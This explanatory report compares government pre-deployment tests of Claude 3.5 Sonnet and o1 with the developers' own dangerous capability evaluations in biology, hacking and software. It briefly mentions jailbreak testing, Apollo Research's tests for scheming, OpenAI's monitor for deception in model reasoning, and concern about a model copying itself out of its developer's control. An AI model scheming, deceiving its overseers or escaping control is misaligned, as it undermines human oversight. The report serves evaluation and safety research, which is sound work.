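# Overlap between government pre-deployment tests and AI developers' own dangerous capability evaluations

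## The joint government tests and what the developers had already tested

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that would help someone cause serious harm, such as assisting with a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. AI developers run these evaluations on their own models. Since 2024, government bodies in the United States and the United Kingdom have run them too, sometimes before the developer has released the model, in what are called pre-deployment tests.

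In two cases from late 2024, both the government testers and the developer published reports. The US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Safety Institute (US AISI and UK AISI) jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on October 22, 2024, and then o1, which OpenAI released on December 5. Both times they tested biology, hacking and software work, and both developers had their own tests in the same areas. The institutes had little time and limited staff, so it matters whether their tests added anything to the developers' own. That depends on how much of the work was the same, and two tests on the same subject can differ in almost every other way.

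### The institutes and their agreements

The US institute grew out of a 2023 executive order by President Biden. It belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement agency. Its British counterpart is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

In August 2024 the US institute signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, which NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* presented as the first of their kind between the US government and industry. The memoranda gave the institute access to major new models before and after public release, according to the American National Standards Institute's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024). They also provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI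 and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes the memoranda as not legally binding. The testers therefore depended on the developer's cooperation for what they received and when.

Both institutes have since been renamed, the UK's as the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and the US's as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The US name has apparently changed again. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), published in November 2026, gives it as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department whose officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) noted that the center had no permanent leader at that point.

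The testing has expanded. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. The new agreements allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other parts of the government may take part. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI policy. A spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continue under updated memoranda.

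CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that in August 2026 the administration finalized a framework for such testing, under an order that asks companies to share previews of powerful new models with the government before release. The framework is voluntary, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The legal basis for testing is therefore much the same as in 2024, but there are now more companies involved and many more tests.

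### Why developers test for themselves

Developers use their own evaluations to make decisions they have to make anyway. Anthropic, for example, has to decide which AI Safety Level (ASL) a model belongs to under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Higher levels require stronger security and stronger safeguards, meaning the training and filters that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet reports tests on hacking, autonomous capabilities, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic found the model stronger than its predecessor in all three areas, but not strong enough in any of them to need ASL-3 safeguards.

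The 2024 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tied test results more directly to whether OpenAI could deploy a model or keep developing it. It covered four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI rated a model low, medium, high or critical in each category, once without its safety measures and once with them. According to the o1 system card, which reports the model's tests and safety measures, OpenAI could deploy only models rated medium or below with safety measures in place, and could continue developing only those rated high or below (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the test results and assigned the ratings. It rated o1 medium overall, which allowed release.

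The institutes ran most of their tests on the new model and on several reference models already on the market, and reported the difference. For the Claude test, the reference models were the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview; for the o1 test, they added the upgraded Claude. The reasoning is that someone who wants to misuse AI can already use the older models, so what matters is how much the new one adds. The developers also made comparisons with older models, but they ultimately wanted to determine whether the new model had crossed a threshold, and the institutes had no such threshold. How much a model adds to what is already available doesn't determine whether it crosses a threshold, so even with identical tasks, the two sides would have used the scores for different purposes.

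OpenAI published scores for most of its dangerous capability tests on o1. Anthropic described its results for the three risk areas without giving scores, so for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, outsiders can compare what each side tested but not the results.

### How a joint test ran

In their report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI set out a procedure that they later used, with one change, for o1:

1. The developer gave both institutes access to the model for a limited period before release.
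2. Staff ran trial versions of the tests on a development set, a group of practice tasks, and read through the results for faults that might make the model look weaker than it was.
3. They changed prompts and test environments to remove those faults.
4. They ran the full set of tests.
5. They reviewed the results, wrote them up and shared their initial findings with the developer before the model came out.

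The procedure for o1 differed after step 4. Some faults remained after the full run, so staff went back to the development set to work on them further, then ran the whole set of tests again.

Testers adjust their prompts on practice tasks because adjusting them on the scored tasks would inflate the score. For hacking, the UK institute practised on separate challenges in the same format. For software work, it used variants of some of the test tasks, which it kept out of the final run. Even so, the institute made a few repairs to the Claude test after the full hacking run. It corrected a Python tool that had been timing out, and it gave credit for some answers that the model had found but submitted in the wrong format because the instructions were ambiguous.

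Nearly all this effort raises scores, as intended. It is called elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools or extra training. A test that misses a real ability misleads people deciding on safeguards. But elicitation takes time, and different teams will find different faults, which is one reason two competent testers can reach different scores on the same tasks.

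"Joint" is also slightly misleading, because the institutes consulted each other on methods and interpretation but each ran its own tests. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* calls these tests "separate but complementary". Counting the developer's, each model went through at least three sets of tests. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* records that the US institute also drew on the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency for hacking, and on the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security for biology.

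#### The agent loop

Some of the tests were plain question-and-answer. For hacking and software, the institutes ran the model as an agent, which means that it could use tools and work through a task over many steps. The software that makes this possible is the scaffold. Theirs repeated a simple cycle:

- The scaffold sends the model a prompt with the task, a description of the tools, and a record of everything the agent has done so far.
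- The model replies with its next action.
- The scaffold turns the reply into a command, runs it on an isolated virtual machine, and adds the output to the record.

The cycle continues until the agent finishes or uses up its budget, which for the US institute's hacking tasks was 100 messages. The tools included a command line, a Python interpreter, file editing and, for hacking tasks, Ghidra, a program that turns compiled software back into something closer to readable code. The agent also had a tool for submitting its solution, which ended the attempt on most tasks. The agent could continue after a wrong submission on tasks where a real user could easily see whether the solution had worked.

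This is a basic design. METR, a research nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, tested o1 separately and found that whether it outperformed a model already on the market depended on the scaffold. With a simple scaffold, o1 seemed to do worse than that model. With a slightly adapted one, which among other changes chose between six options at each step, o1 did better than the other model had done with the simple scaffold.

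#### Pass@N

The institutes reported many agent results as Pass@N, the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in N attempts. If a model solves a task in only one of ten attempts, the task counts as solved under Pass@10 but as only a tenth solved under Pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt.

Pass@10 is the more useful figure when failed attempts have little consequence and success is obvious. For example, an attacker trying to break into a server knows whether an attempt worked and can try again. Pass@10 makes less sense for a multiple-choice question about a laboratory procedure, because someone who does not know the answer cannot tell which of ten replies is correct. The US institute therefore used plain accuracy for its main biology results.

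Two such figures are comparable only if they use the same N. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − 0.9^N, which is 65% for ten attempts and 72% for twelve. The institutes gave models ten attempts at hacking tasks and OpenAI gave o1 twelve, so this difference alone would make OpenAI's figures slightly higher. The limits on each attempt also differed, as OpenAI allowed up to 60 rounds of tool use and the US institute allowed 100 messages.

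#### The standard error over tasks

Each score is an average over a set of tasks, and a different set would have given a different average. To show how much the choice of tasks matters, the institutes gave a standard error, which is the standard deviation of the scores across tasks divided by the square root of the number of tasks. The US institute's hacking suite, for example, had 40 tasks. A model that solved 18 of them would score 45%, with a standard error of √(0.45 × 0.55 / 39), or about 8 percentage points, and a rough 95% interval of 29% to 61%.

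That formula divides by 39 instead of 40, following US AISI and UK AISI (2024) in the o1 report, where they divide by the square root of the number of tasks minus one. In the Claude report, they divided by the square root of the full number. The two formulas may give the same result, because there are two common ways to calculate a standard deviation and the right pairing cancels the difference. At most, the errors differ by about 1% for 40 tasks and 6% for nine.

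The error bars leave out a more important source of error, the design of the agent. They reflect the choice of tasks, and the institutes warn in the o1 report that they do not show how much results would change with a different agent design. METR's experience with scaffolds suggests that results could change a good deal. Running more tasks through the same scaffold would shrink the error bars without showing how much the scaffold matters, whereas a separate team with its own scaffold would learn something about that, even on tasks someone else had already run.

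### Who tested what

The list below shows the areas each tester covered for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. LAB-Bench is a public set of multiple-choice questions on practical biology research. Cybench is a public set of capture-the-flag tasks, which are hacking exercises where the solver must find a hidden string in a deliberately vulnerable system. MLAgentBench is a public set of tasks in which an agent has to improve a machine learning model. HarmBench is a public collection of harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer such requests despite its safeguards.

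| Domain | Anthropic | US institute | UK institute | Outside evaluators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology and other CBRN | Automated knowledge tests; tests of whether the model helps non-experts do better; manual red-teaming | Five LAB-Bench question sets, two of them with and without software tools | Tested, findings unpublished | None named |
| Hacking | Capture-the-flag tasks in five categories | 40 Cybench tasks | 47 capture-the-flag tasks, 32 of them private; hands-on probing by experts | None named |
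| Software and AI development | Software engineering tasks, as an early sign of autonomy | Nine MLAgentBench tasks | Tasks in software engineering, machine learning and general reasoning | None named |
| Safeguards | Refusal tests; red-teaming in 14 policy areas and six languages | Mostly public jailbreaks, on HarmBench requests | Public and private jailbreaks, on chat and agent requests | Unnamed third parties |
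| Domain not stated | – | – | – | METR, an independent assessment |

For o1, the developer's testing was broader and the governments' was narrower. Apollo Research studies the risk of AI systems deceiving the people who run them. It uses "scheming" to mean a model covertly pursuing goals its developers or users do not share.

| Domain | OpenAI | US institute | UK institute | Outside evaluators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
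| Biology and chemistry | Long-form questions on creating a biological threat; comparisons with experts; laboratory troubleshooting; agent tasks with biological tools | Five LAB-Bench question sets, two of them with and without software tools | Tested, findings unpublished | Specialists working within OpenAI's own tests |
| Radiological and nuclear | Expert probing; two multiple-choice sets | – | – | Specialists working within OpenAI's own tests |
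| Hacking | Over 100 capture-the-flag tasks, from high-school to professional level | 40 Cybench tasks | 47 capture-the-flag tasks, 32 of them private | Open-ended red-teaming |
| Software, AI development and autonomy | Job interview questions; repairs to real code; machine learning competitions; tasks in acquiring resources | MLAgentBench tasks | Tasks in software engineering, machine learning and general reasoning | METR, multi-step agent tasks |
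| Persuasion | Four tests of persuasion and manipulation | – | – | – |
| Deception and scheming | A monitor for deception in the model's reasoning | – | – | Apollo Research, tests for scheming |
| Safeguards | Refusal and jailbreak tests | – | – | Gray Swan, a public jailbreaking contest |

In each table, the developer and both institutes have entries for biology, hacking and software. The UK institute did not publish its biology findings, however, so readers can compare only two testers' results in that area. The developers also may not have finished testing before the governments began. OpenAI evaluated o1 throughout its training and ran a final set of tests just before launch, so some of its testing probably overlapped with the governments'.

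### Four kinds of overlap

A shared row in these tables means the testers covered the same domain, which is the loosest kind of overlap. Two tests can also share a harm scenario, a task set or a model version, and they can share any one of these without the others.

The harm scenario describes who does what with the model and how that causes damage. Scenarios can differ widely within a single domain, such as biology. OpenAI built its long-form questions around five stages of making a biological threat, from the first idea to release, and asked whether o1 would help someone get through them. The US institute tested skills such as reading DNA sequences and correcting laboratory protocols, which a vaccine researcher needs as much as an attacker does. In the Claude report, the institutes state that these evaluations covered only practical research, not weapons knowledge. A model could do well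 on one kind of test and badly on the other, so neither organisation's result makes the other's redundant.

The software tasks look similar, but the concerns behind them differ. OpenAI was concerned that a model might copy itself out of the company's control, improve itself or gather resources. Anthropic treated ordinary software engineering skill as an early sign of such autonomy. The institutes were interested more broadly in how AI speeds up AI development, including when a harmless-looking model helps someone build a specialized harmful one.

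The task sets, meaning the actual questions or exercises, partly overlapped. OpenAI took 108 questions on laboratory protocols from LAB-Bench's ProtocolQA, and the US institute also ran 108 ProtocolQA questions on o1. OpenAI had rewritten them to require a short written answer, while the institute kept the multiple-choice form. The UK institute adapted just over half of its families of software tasks from METR, which was testing o1 with its own suite, and took another family from a collection that OpenAI had published. Tests from the same source can share the same mistakes. If a task rewards the wrong thing, everyone who uses it will measure the wrong thing, and their agreement will seem more reassuring than it should.

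Finally, testers do not all get the same version of a model. Developers save many versions during training, known as checkpoints. Results from two checkpoints are evidence about two slightly different models, even when the tests are otherwise identical.

A second test strictly repeats the first only when all four match, and even then the two teams may differ in their elicitation. No published test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1 can be shown to meet that standard. The tests using ProtocolQA material come closest, but they differed in question format and in the version of o1.

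### Which version of o1 each tester had

The o1 reports are unusually open about versions. The institutes worked with an early one that had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. They adapted by adjusting their prompts and adding simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, but they thought that a version better trained for tool use might score higher on many of the tests. It also lacked some of the safety measures planned for the public release. (Elsewhere in the same report, US AISI and UK AISI identify the tested model with the one released on December 5. The tool faults and the missing safety measures suggest that "early version" is the more accurate description.)

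OpenAI reported on two kinds of o1, a near-final model with its safety training and a research version without the additional safety training. OpenAI never meant to release the research version and used it to look for the worst case. When OpenAI asked biology experts to compare model answers with human ones, it left the safety-trained models out of the overall results because they consistently refused to answer questions about certain stages of making a weapon. Since refusals can hide ability, a tester who had only those models would have learned little about what they could do.

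METR tested an earlier checkpoint than the one OpenAI reported on and had similar problems to the institutes. It estimated that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, including cases where the model did not use its tools correctly. OpenAI had not told METR which tool formats it had used in training. Other outside testers worked with various checkpoints between October and early December 2024. Less information is available for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institutes say they tested a pre-deployment version, and Anthropic does not identify the checkpoint behind its own results.

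These differences limit what anyone can conclude when the results for o1 disagree. If the institutes' score in some domain is lower than OpenAI's, the cause could be the tasks, the scaffold or a fault in tool use that OpenAI later fixed. The institutes could find out which only by rerunning their tests on the final model. Because they tested an early checkpoint, they also could not have caught any ability that o1 gained between that version and the released one. OpenAI's final sweep might have caught it, and so might the outside testers who had access to checkpoints into early December.

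Elicitation was unequal for a related reason. OpenAI could retrain o1 to bring out a particular ability, and lists custom training among its methods, while the institutes worked with prompts and scaffolds. NIST reported in May 2026 that developers now frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. This has since narrowed the gap by dealing with the problem of refusals, though NIST did not say how close those models are to the ones the public eventually gets.

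## Biology: the same questions asked in different ways

The 2024 tests came closest to repeating each other in biology. OpenAI and the US institute both tested o1 on the 108 ProtocolQA questions from LAB-Bench, though they used different formats and compared o1 with different experts. OpenAI also ran many tests about biological threats, and the institutes published nothing comparable.

### LAB-Bench, with and without tools

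The research organisation FutureHouse built LAB-Bench to test models on practical research tasks, such as working out how to join pieces of DNA. Its public version had 1,967 multiple-choice questions in eight sets. According to US AISI and UK AISI, models were already at or near expert level on many tests of textbook knowledge, so slightly higher scores on those tests would have been little evidence about risk. LAB-Bench was closer to real laboratory work, and it came with scores from PhD-level experts.

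The US institute used five of the eight sets. It thought the sequence, cloning and protocol questions might be the most relevant to biological risk, because they cover the core skills for working with biological agents. The table compares the two models with the experts. The models had software tools for the first two sets.

| Question set | Subject | Questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
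| SeqQA | Reading and manipulating DNA and protein sequences | 600 | Slightly better than experts | Worse, but close |
| CloningScenarios | Multi-step plans for combining DNA | 33 | Much worse | Worse on a single answer |
| ProtocolQA | Finding and fixing faults in laboratory procedures | 108 | Much worse | Worse |
| FigQA | Interpreting figures in research papers | 181 | Much worse | Worse |
| TableQA | Interpreting tables in research papers | 244 | Similar | Similar |

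These comparisons depend on a scoring choice. LAB-Bench lets people decline a question by answering that they have too little information, and the experts sometimes did so. The institute made the models answer every question. To compensate, it credited the experts with the score of a random guess on each question they had declined (a quarter of a point if there are four options). When it ran the test again with the option to decline, the models answered fewer questions than the experts had and still got a smaller share of their answers right.

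The experts had also been free to use software on the sequence and cloning questions. The institute therefore gave the models a Python interpreter with packages for handling sequences, designing primers (the short strands that start the copying of DNA) and simulating cloning. It also ran both sets of questions without these tools.

The tools greatly improved both models' results on the DNA sequence questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored well below the experts without them and slightly above with them, and o1 came close to expert level with them. This is probably because many sequence questions involve searching or counting along a string of letters, which a few lines of code can do reliably. Whether a tester found Claude better or worse than experts on the same 600 questions would therefore have depended on whether the test included the tools.

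Claude's lead over o1 is harder to interpret here. For the first joint test, the institutes had tuned their agents particularly for the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The early version of o1 they received later had trouble calling tools. Either could explain some of the gap.

Tools made little difference to scores on the cloning questions, but asking each question repeatedly raised them. US AISI and UK AISI report that when the US institute asked o1 each question 20 times and took the most common answer, o1 matched the experts. Suppose a model picks the right option 40% of the time and each of three wrong options 20% of the time. A single answer is usually wrong, but the most common of 20 answers will usually be right. If the model instead picks a wrong option most often, repetition makes the final answer more likely to be wrong. Unlike Pass@10, this method works for someone who cannot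 recognise the correct answer, so it is a fair estimate of what a patient novice could get out of the model.

However, there were only 33 cloning questions, so each is worth 3 percentage points. A model that got half of them right would have a standard error of about 9 points, so the reported match with the experts is imprecise. The institute did not try the same method on the sequence questions because asking 600 questions 20 times each would have cost too much.

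### OpenAI's tests about threats

OpenAI's tests on o1 were more directly about weapons. They included long-form questions on the five stages of making a biological threat. OpenAI wrote the questions and marking schemes with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work. An earlier model, o1-preview, marked the answers, and OpenAI checked its marking against a biosecurity expert's. The research version of o1, without the additional safety training, did well on the four physical stages, from acquiring an agent to releasing it, but poorly on the first stage, coming up with the idea.

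OpenAI then had 46 biology experts compare answers from several models with answers written by other experts. The human answers were picked at random from the top three that experts with internet access had produced for an earlier test. The judges preferred the research version of o1 75% of the time for accuracy, 69% for ease of understanding, and 80% for ease of carrying out the procedure. They judged ease of carrying out a procedure only by reading it, since the comparison did not involve carrying any of them out.

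Several of the other tests produced less impressive results:

- Six biologists used o1 for a week to answer the long-form questions. All six found it significantly more useful than the internet alone, mainly because it sped up their searching. Two said it was significantly helpful in giving them information they would not have found online. It also sometimes made up details.
- On 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, the safety-trained o1 scored 59%. The questions included images, and o1 had to pick one option for each.
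- As an agent, o1 found a particular virus's genome in a public database in 83% of attempts with OpenAI's own scaffolds, but in only 17% with browser software from an outside company. It never managed to order DNA with either.
- Specialists from the firm Signature Science worked through 34 scenarios to see whether the research version could help design new chemical or biological weapons. They rated 22 medium risk and 12 low. They found that o1 could pull together published work effectively, but that it added little beyond existing resources when it came to designing something both new and feasible.

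OpenAI concluded that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, which met its threshold for medium risk. It did not think o1 would enable non-experts to make one, because they would lack the hands-on laboratory skills.

In the expert comparisons, o1 looked better than experts, but on LAB-Bench it looked mostly worse. Both findings could be right. A judge comparing two written answers will tend to reward a clear and thorough account of the literature, which o1 was good at writing. A question about a failed experiment has a specific fault to find, and a well-written answer that misses it gets no credit. The two sides also used different versions of o1, which adds uncertainty, but the difference in tasks seems large enough to produce these results by itself.

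Nobody outside Anthropic can make this kind of comparison for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Anthropic gives no scores and does not name the question sets. It names the kinds of test it ran and reports improvement in both knowledge and skills. Anthropic might have run LAB-Bench itself that autumn, in which case the institute would have repeated Anthropic's work almost exactly, or it might have run nothing similar.

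### ProtocolQA in two formats

The 108 ProtocolQA questions show the effect that changing only the format can have. Each one gives a common laboratory procedure with a serious error added, describes what happened when someone followed it, and asks for a fix. In an invented example, the procedure is for copying a long piece of DNA, but the copying step has been cut from three minutes to ten seconds, so no product appears.

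In the US institute's multiple-choice test, an answer such as "Lengthen the copying step" would be one of at least four options, and a model could choose it by recognising the fault or by ruling out the other options. In OpenAI's version, the model had to find the fault and write out the fix, which OpenAI considered harder and more realistic.

Guessing alone creates a sizeable gap between scores on the multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a test. If a model can answer a share *k* of the questions without seeing the options and picks at random among four options on the rest, its expected multiple-choice score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A model that can answer 40% of the questions would score 40% on the open-ended version and, on average, 55% on the multiple-choice one. The gap is wider if the model can also rule out some of the wrong options.

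OpenAI needed new human scores after changing the format, because the LAB-Bench experts had answered multiple-choice questions. It recruited 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. Their median score was 42%, and their consensus answers scored 57%. All the models, including o1, scored below both. On BioLP-Bench, a similar short-answer test, o1 also scored below the experts, with 33% to 34% against a published expert average of 38.4%.

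Both testers found that o1 was worse than experts at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Because they used the same questions, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated tests would be. OpenAI's version still adds evidence because it removes the multiple-choice options. With those options, a model might look worse than experts only because they are better at eliminating wrong answers, or look better than it is because it can eliminate some itself.

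The US institute also tested how question format affected scores. It converted five types of multiple-choice sequence question, 40 of each, to free response. It chose types with a single unambiguous answer so that a computer could mark them, and staff read the transcripts to check the conversion. Without the answer options, o1 and most of the reference models generally scored lower.

The one exception was a question type about how many pieces an enzyme would cut a DNA molecule into. Staff thought the answer options gave little help on these questions, since a model either finds the cutting sites or doesn't.

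Some of the drop came from strict marking. US AISI and UK AISI describe many answers that were off by one, such as a length of 380 where the answer key had 379. In the multiple-choice version, a model that calculated 380 and saw 379 among the options would probably have chosen it and received full credit. For many laboratory purposes, the difference would not matter. Multiple choice overstates ability when the options help the model find the answer, and automatically marked free response can understate it when a useful answer does not match the key. Free response is still closer to how people use these models, because someone asking about a failed experiment usually has no list of possible answers to give the model.

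Neither format overcomes the main limit of the institute's test, which left out knowledge of weapons. In the o1 report, the institutes wrote that the US institute remained uncertain how o1's abilities would translate into real-world risk, and that multiple-choice tests are most useful for showing that a model falls well short of experts. Once a model reaches expert level, testers need other evidence. The institutes suggested uplift studies, in which people carry out real laboratory tasks with and without the model's help.

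### Claude Opus 4.5 and the end of LAB-Bench's usefulness

A year later, LAB-Bench was close to that point. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 includes four of the five sets the US institute had used, omitting TableQA. The model scored 91% on ProtocolQA, 85% on SeqQA, 76% on CloningScenarios and 69% on FigQA, beating the human baseline on all but FigQA. It had no bioinformatics tools, so its SeqQA score might have been higher in the institute's set-up. However, Anthropic reports the best score from several checkpoints, whereas a tester with access to one checkpoint could report only that checkpoint's score.

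By then the US institute, now CAISI, was doing the weapons-related testing that it had left out in 2024. Over a one-week window, including at least two or three days of red-teaming (trying to draw out dangerous help), it examined whether Claude Opus 4.5 could suggest accurate biological protocols and come up with creative ideas for biological threats. Anthropic describes the exercise but gives no findings from it.

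The tests still overlapped in expert red-teaming. Anthropic also had a bioengineering and biosecurity expert spend two days discussing the design of biological weapons with the model. The expert judged some of its ideas for enhanced threats to be credible, which had not happened with earlier models. CAISI's red-teaming covered much of the same ground, but the public record does not show whether it reached the same conclusion. Two short exercises that depend on expert judgement could easily reach different conclusions, so a second one is probably more useful here than a second run of LAB-Bench.

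Anthropic had meanwhile started running studies similar to the uplift studies the institutes had recommended, but on paper rather than in a laboratory. It asked PhD-level experts to write a complete protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Those with access to Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic had decided in advance to treat anything above 2 as an important signal. The assisted protocols still contained an average of 5.8 critical failures, each defined as a failure that would probably make a protocol unworkable on its own.

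Differences in question format also continued to make scores hard to compare. Anthropic used a virology test from SecureBio in which the model must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 48%, against an expert average of 22%. o1 scored 59% on the SecureBio questions that OpenAI used, but it had to choose only one option per question. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, shares the multiple-selection test among the major developers, so their tests now overlap with each other's as well as with those of governments.

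### Biology and chemistry tests in 2026

By June 2026, Anthropic no longer used LAB-Bench in its biological risk tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the SecureBio virology test, on which the model scored 45%, and newer tasks based on unpublished data from the company Dyno Therapeutics. In one of these tasks, the model analyses a set of RNA sequences, predicts how others will perform, and designs new ones. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the relevant US job market. Claude Sonnet 5 beat the 90th percentile of this group at prediction but did not beat the 75th at design. Because the sequences are unpublished, the model cannot have learned the answers from its training data, but outside testers also could not repeat the work without Dyno's cooperation.

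Older tests have become less useful more generally. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed results statistically and found that many questions no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones. Recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks that researchers think matter most for real-world risk. When SecureBio tested two unreleased checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model exceeded all the expert scores on SecureBio's question-and-answer tests. Its results on tasks for agents were also strong, but less conclusive.

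As question sets have become less useful, developers have come to rely more on tests involving people. In a review of the public evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR found that Anthropic's judgement about novel weapons rested mostly on the model's failures in red-teaming with experts and non-experts. Such evidence is expensive to collect, and two teams are unlikely to collect it in the same way.

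In its 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, CAISI found that the model blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than US models did. This tested the model's willingness to help, which LAB-Bench did not measure. CAISI still borrows some material from developers. Its listed benchmarks include FrontierScience, a set of expert-level problems in physics, chemistry and biology that OpenAI created.

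The institute has also begun to help create its own tests. In October 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark developed with the institute, now called CAISSI. According to Sehwag's *Introducing DualChem* (2026), experts from CAISSI and elsewhere in the US government informed its scope and question types. Its 600 questions cover topics such as designing molecules and synthesising compounds, where the same answer could serve legitimate research or do harm. Scale ran about 30 leading models on them. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the models were generally about 50% accurate and the best reached roughly 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use.

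Scale kept the questions private because models can learn the answers to widely distributed tests. The government chose chemistry as the subject, which may have helped avoid repeating the work of at least one developer, because Anthropic did no dedicated red-teaming for chemical weapons on Claude Sonnet 5. It relied on monitoring and on filters that block the most dangerous requests.

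## Hacking: three test suites and a ranking that reversed

OpenAI and the US institute tested o1's hacking in the same format but with different tasks, whereas for biology they asked some of the same questions in different formats. OpenAI and both institutes gave o1 capture-the-flag tasks and ran it as an agent on Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security tools. All three reported how many tasks o1 solved at least once in ten or twelve attempts. Even so, OpenAI found o1 no better at hacking than o1-preview, which it had released three months earlier, while the US institute found o1 ahead.

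### Three sets of tasks

OpenAI took more than a hundred tasks from high-school, college and professional hacking competitions. An in-house expert checked that the college and professional tasks needed real exploitation, such as chaining two or more steps, and that nobody could solve them by copying a textbook example. OpenAI did not apply this check to the high-school tasks, which it left out of its risk evaluations.

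The US institute used Cybench, a public set of 40 tasks that Stanford researchers collected from four professional-level competitions. Each task has a "first solve time", the time the fastest human team took in the competition. These times range from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours and are a rough guide to difficulty, since team sizes varied. The institute fixed bugs in some tasks before using them, and government security specialists reviewed the transcripts afterwards.

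The UK institute had 47 tasks. It took 15 from a public competition called CSAW, and its own staff and outside specialists wrote the other 32, which it kept private. The prompts contained very little information. In one example, the model received only the address where the flag was hidden and an instruction to find it. Reviewers rated each task by the skill a person would need to solve it, so the institute could report results as a level of expertise as well as a percentage.

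The three suites share some gaps that running a third set of capture-the-flag tasks does not fill. None tested social engineering, such as tricking an employee into giving up a password, although many real attacks start that way. The UK institute listed social engineering among the skills it wanted to measure but had no automated test for it.

### o1 against o1-preview

The table gives the scores for the two OpenAI models. OpenAI allowed 12 attempts per task, and the US institute allowed 10.

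| Tasks | o1 | o1-preview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, high-school level | 46% | 50% |
| OpenAI, college level | 13% | 25% |
| OpenAI, professional level | 13% | 16% |
| Cybench, solved at least once | 45% | 35% |
| Cybench, average single attempt | 34.5% | 25.8% |

On Cybench, US AISI and UK AISI give standard errors of 8.0 points for o1's 45% and 7.6 points for o1-preview's 35%. If the two scores came from separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be √(8.0² + 7.6²), or about 11 points, and a 10-point lead would mean very little. But both models attempted the same 40 tasks, and o1 solved everything that o1-preview solved. That makes a more sensitive comparison possible:

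| | o1-preview solved it | o1-preview failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o1 solved it | 14 | 4 |
| o1 failed | 0 | 22 |

Only the four tasks on which the models differed are evidence of which was better. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to win any of these tasks, and the chance of one model winning all four would be 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125. This is a two-sided sign test, and the result is not significant at the usual 0.05 level. Significance would have required at least six such tasks, even if o1 had won them all.

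OpenAI's result is probably no firmer. OpenAI did not say how many tasks it had at each level, but if there were 32 at college level, the scores of 13% and 25% would mean that o1 solved four and o1-preview solved eight. The gap would again be four tasks, and even if o1-preview solved every task that o1 did, the sign test would again give a p-value of 0.125.

The sign test is about whether o1's lead would carry over to other tasks of the same kind. It doesn't cover whether the lead would survive a second run on the same 40 tasks, since a model can solve a task one day and fail it the next. The US institute's reports offer some evidence on this, because it ran the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Cybench for the November report and again, as a reference model, for the December report on o1. Claude solved 13 tasks (32.5%) in the first run and 14 (35%) in the second, and its average success on a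 single attempt rose from 26.5% to 29.8%. The task-by-task results show that GPT-4o dropped from 12 tasks to 11.

Rerunning the test therefore seems to change a score by about one task, much less than o1's lead of four. This estimate is based on only two models, and the institute also changed its agent between the runs. But the results on individual tasks also suggest that o1's lead was more than chance. Of the 18 tasks o1 solved, three were not solved by any reference model. It solved one of these in all ten attempts, which is hard to attribute to luck, another in three attempts, and the third in only one. On another run, o1 could easily have missed that third task and finished with 17, but it would probably still have been ahead.

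The single-attempt averages are a little less reliable than they look. o1-preview's December successes on the 11 tasks that every model solved equal 26.0% of its attempts on all 40 tasks, so its average for the full set should be at least that high. The institutes report 25.8%, the same figure they gave in November, and may have carried the old average over by mistake.

### Possible causes of the reversal

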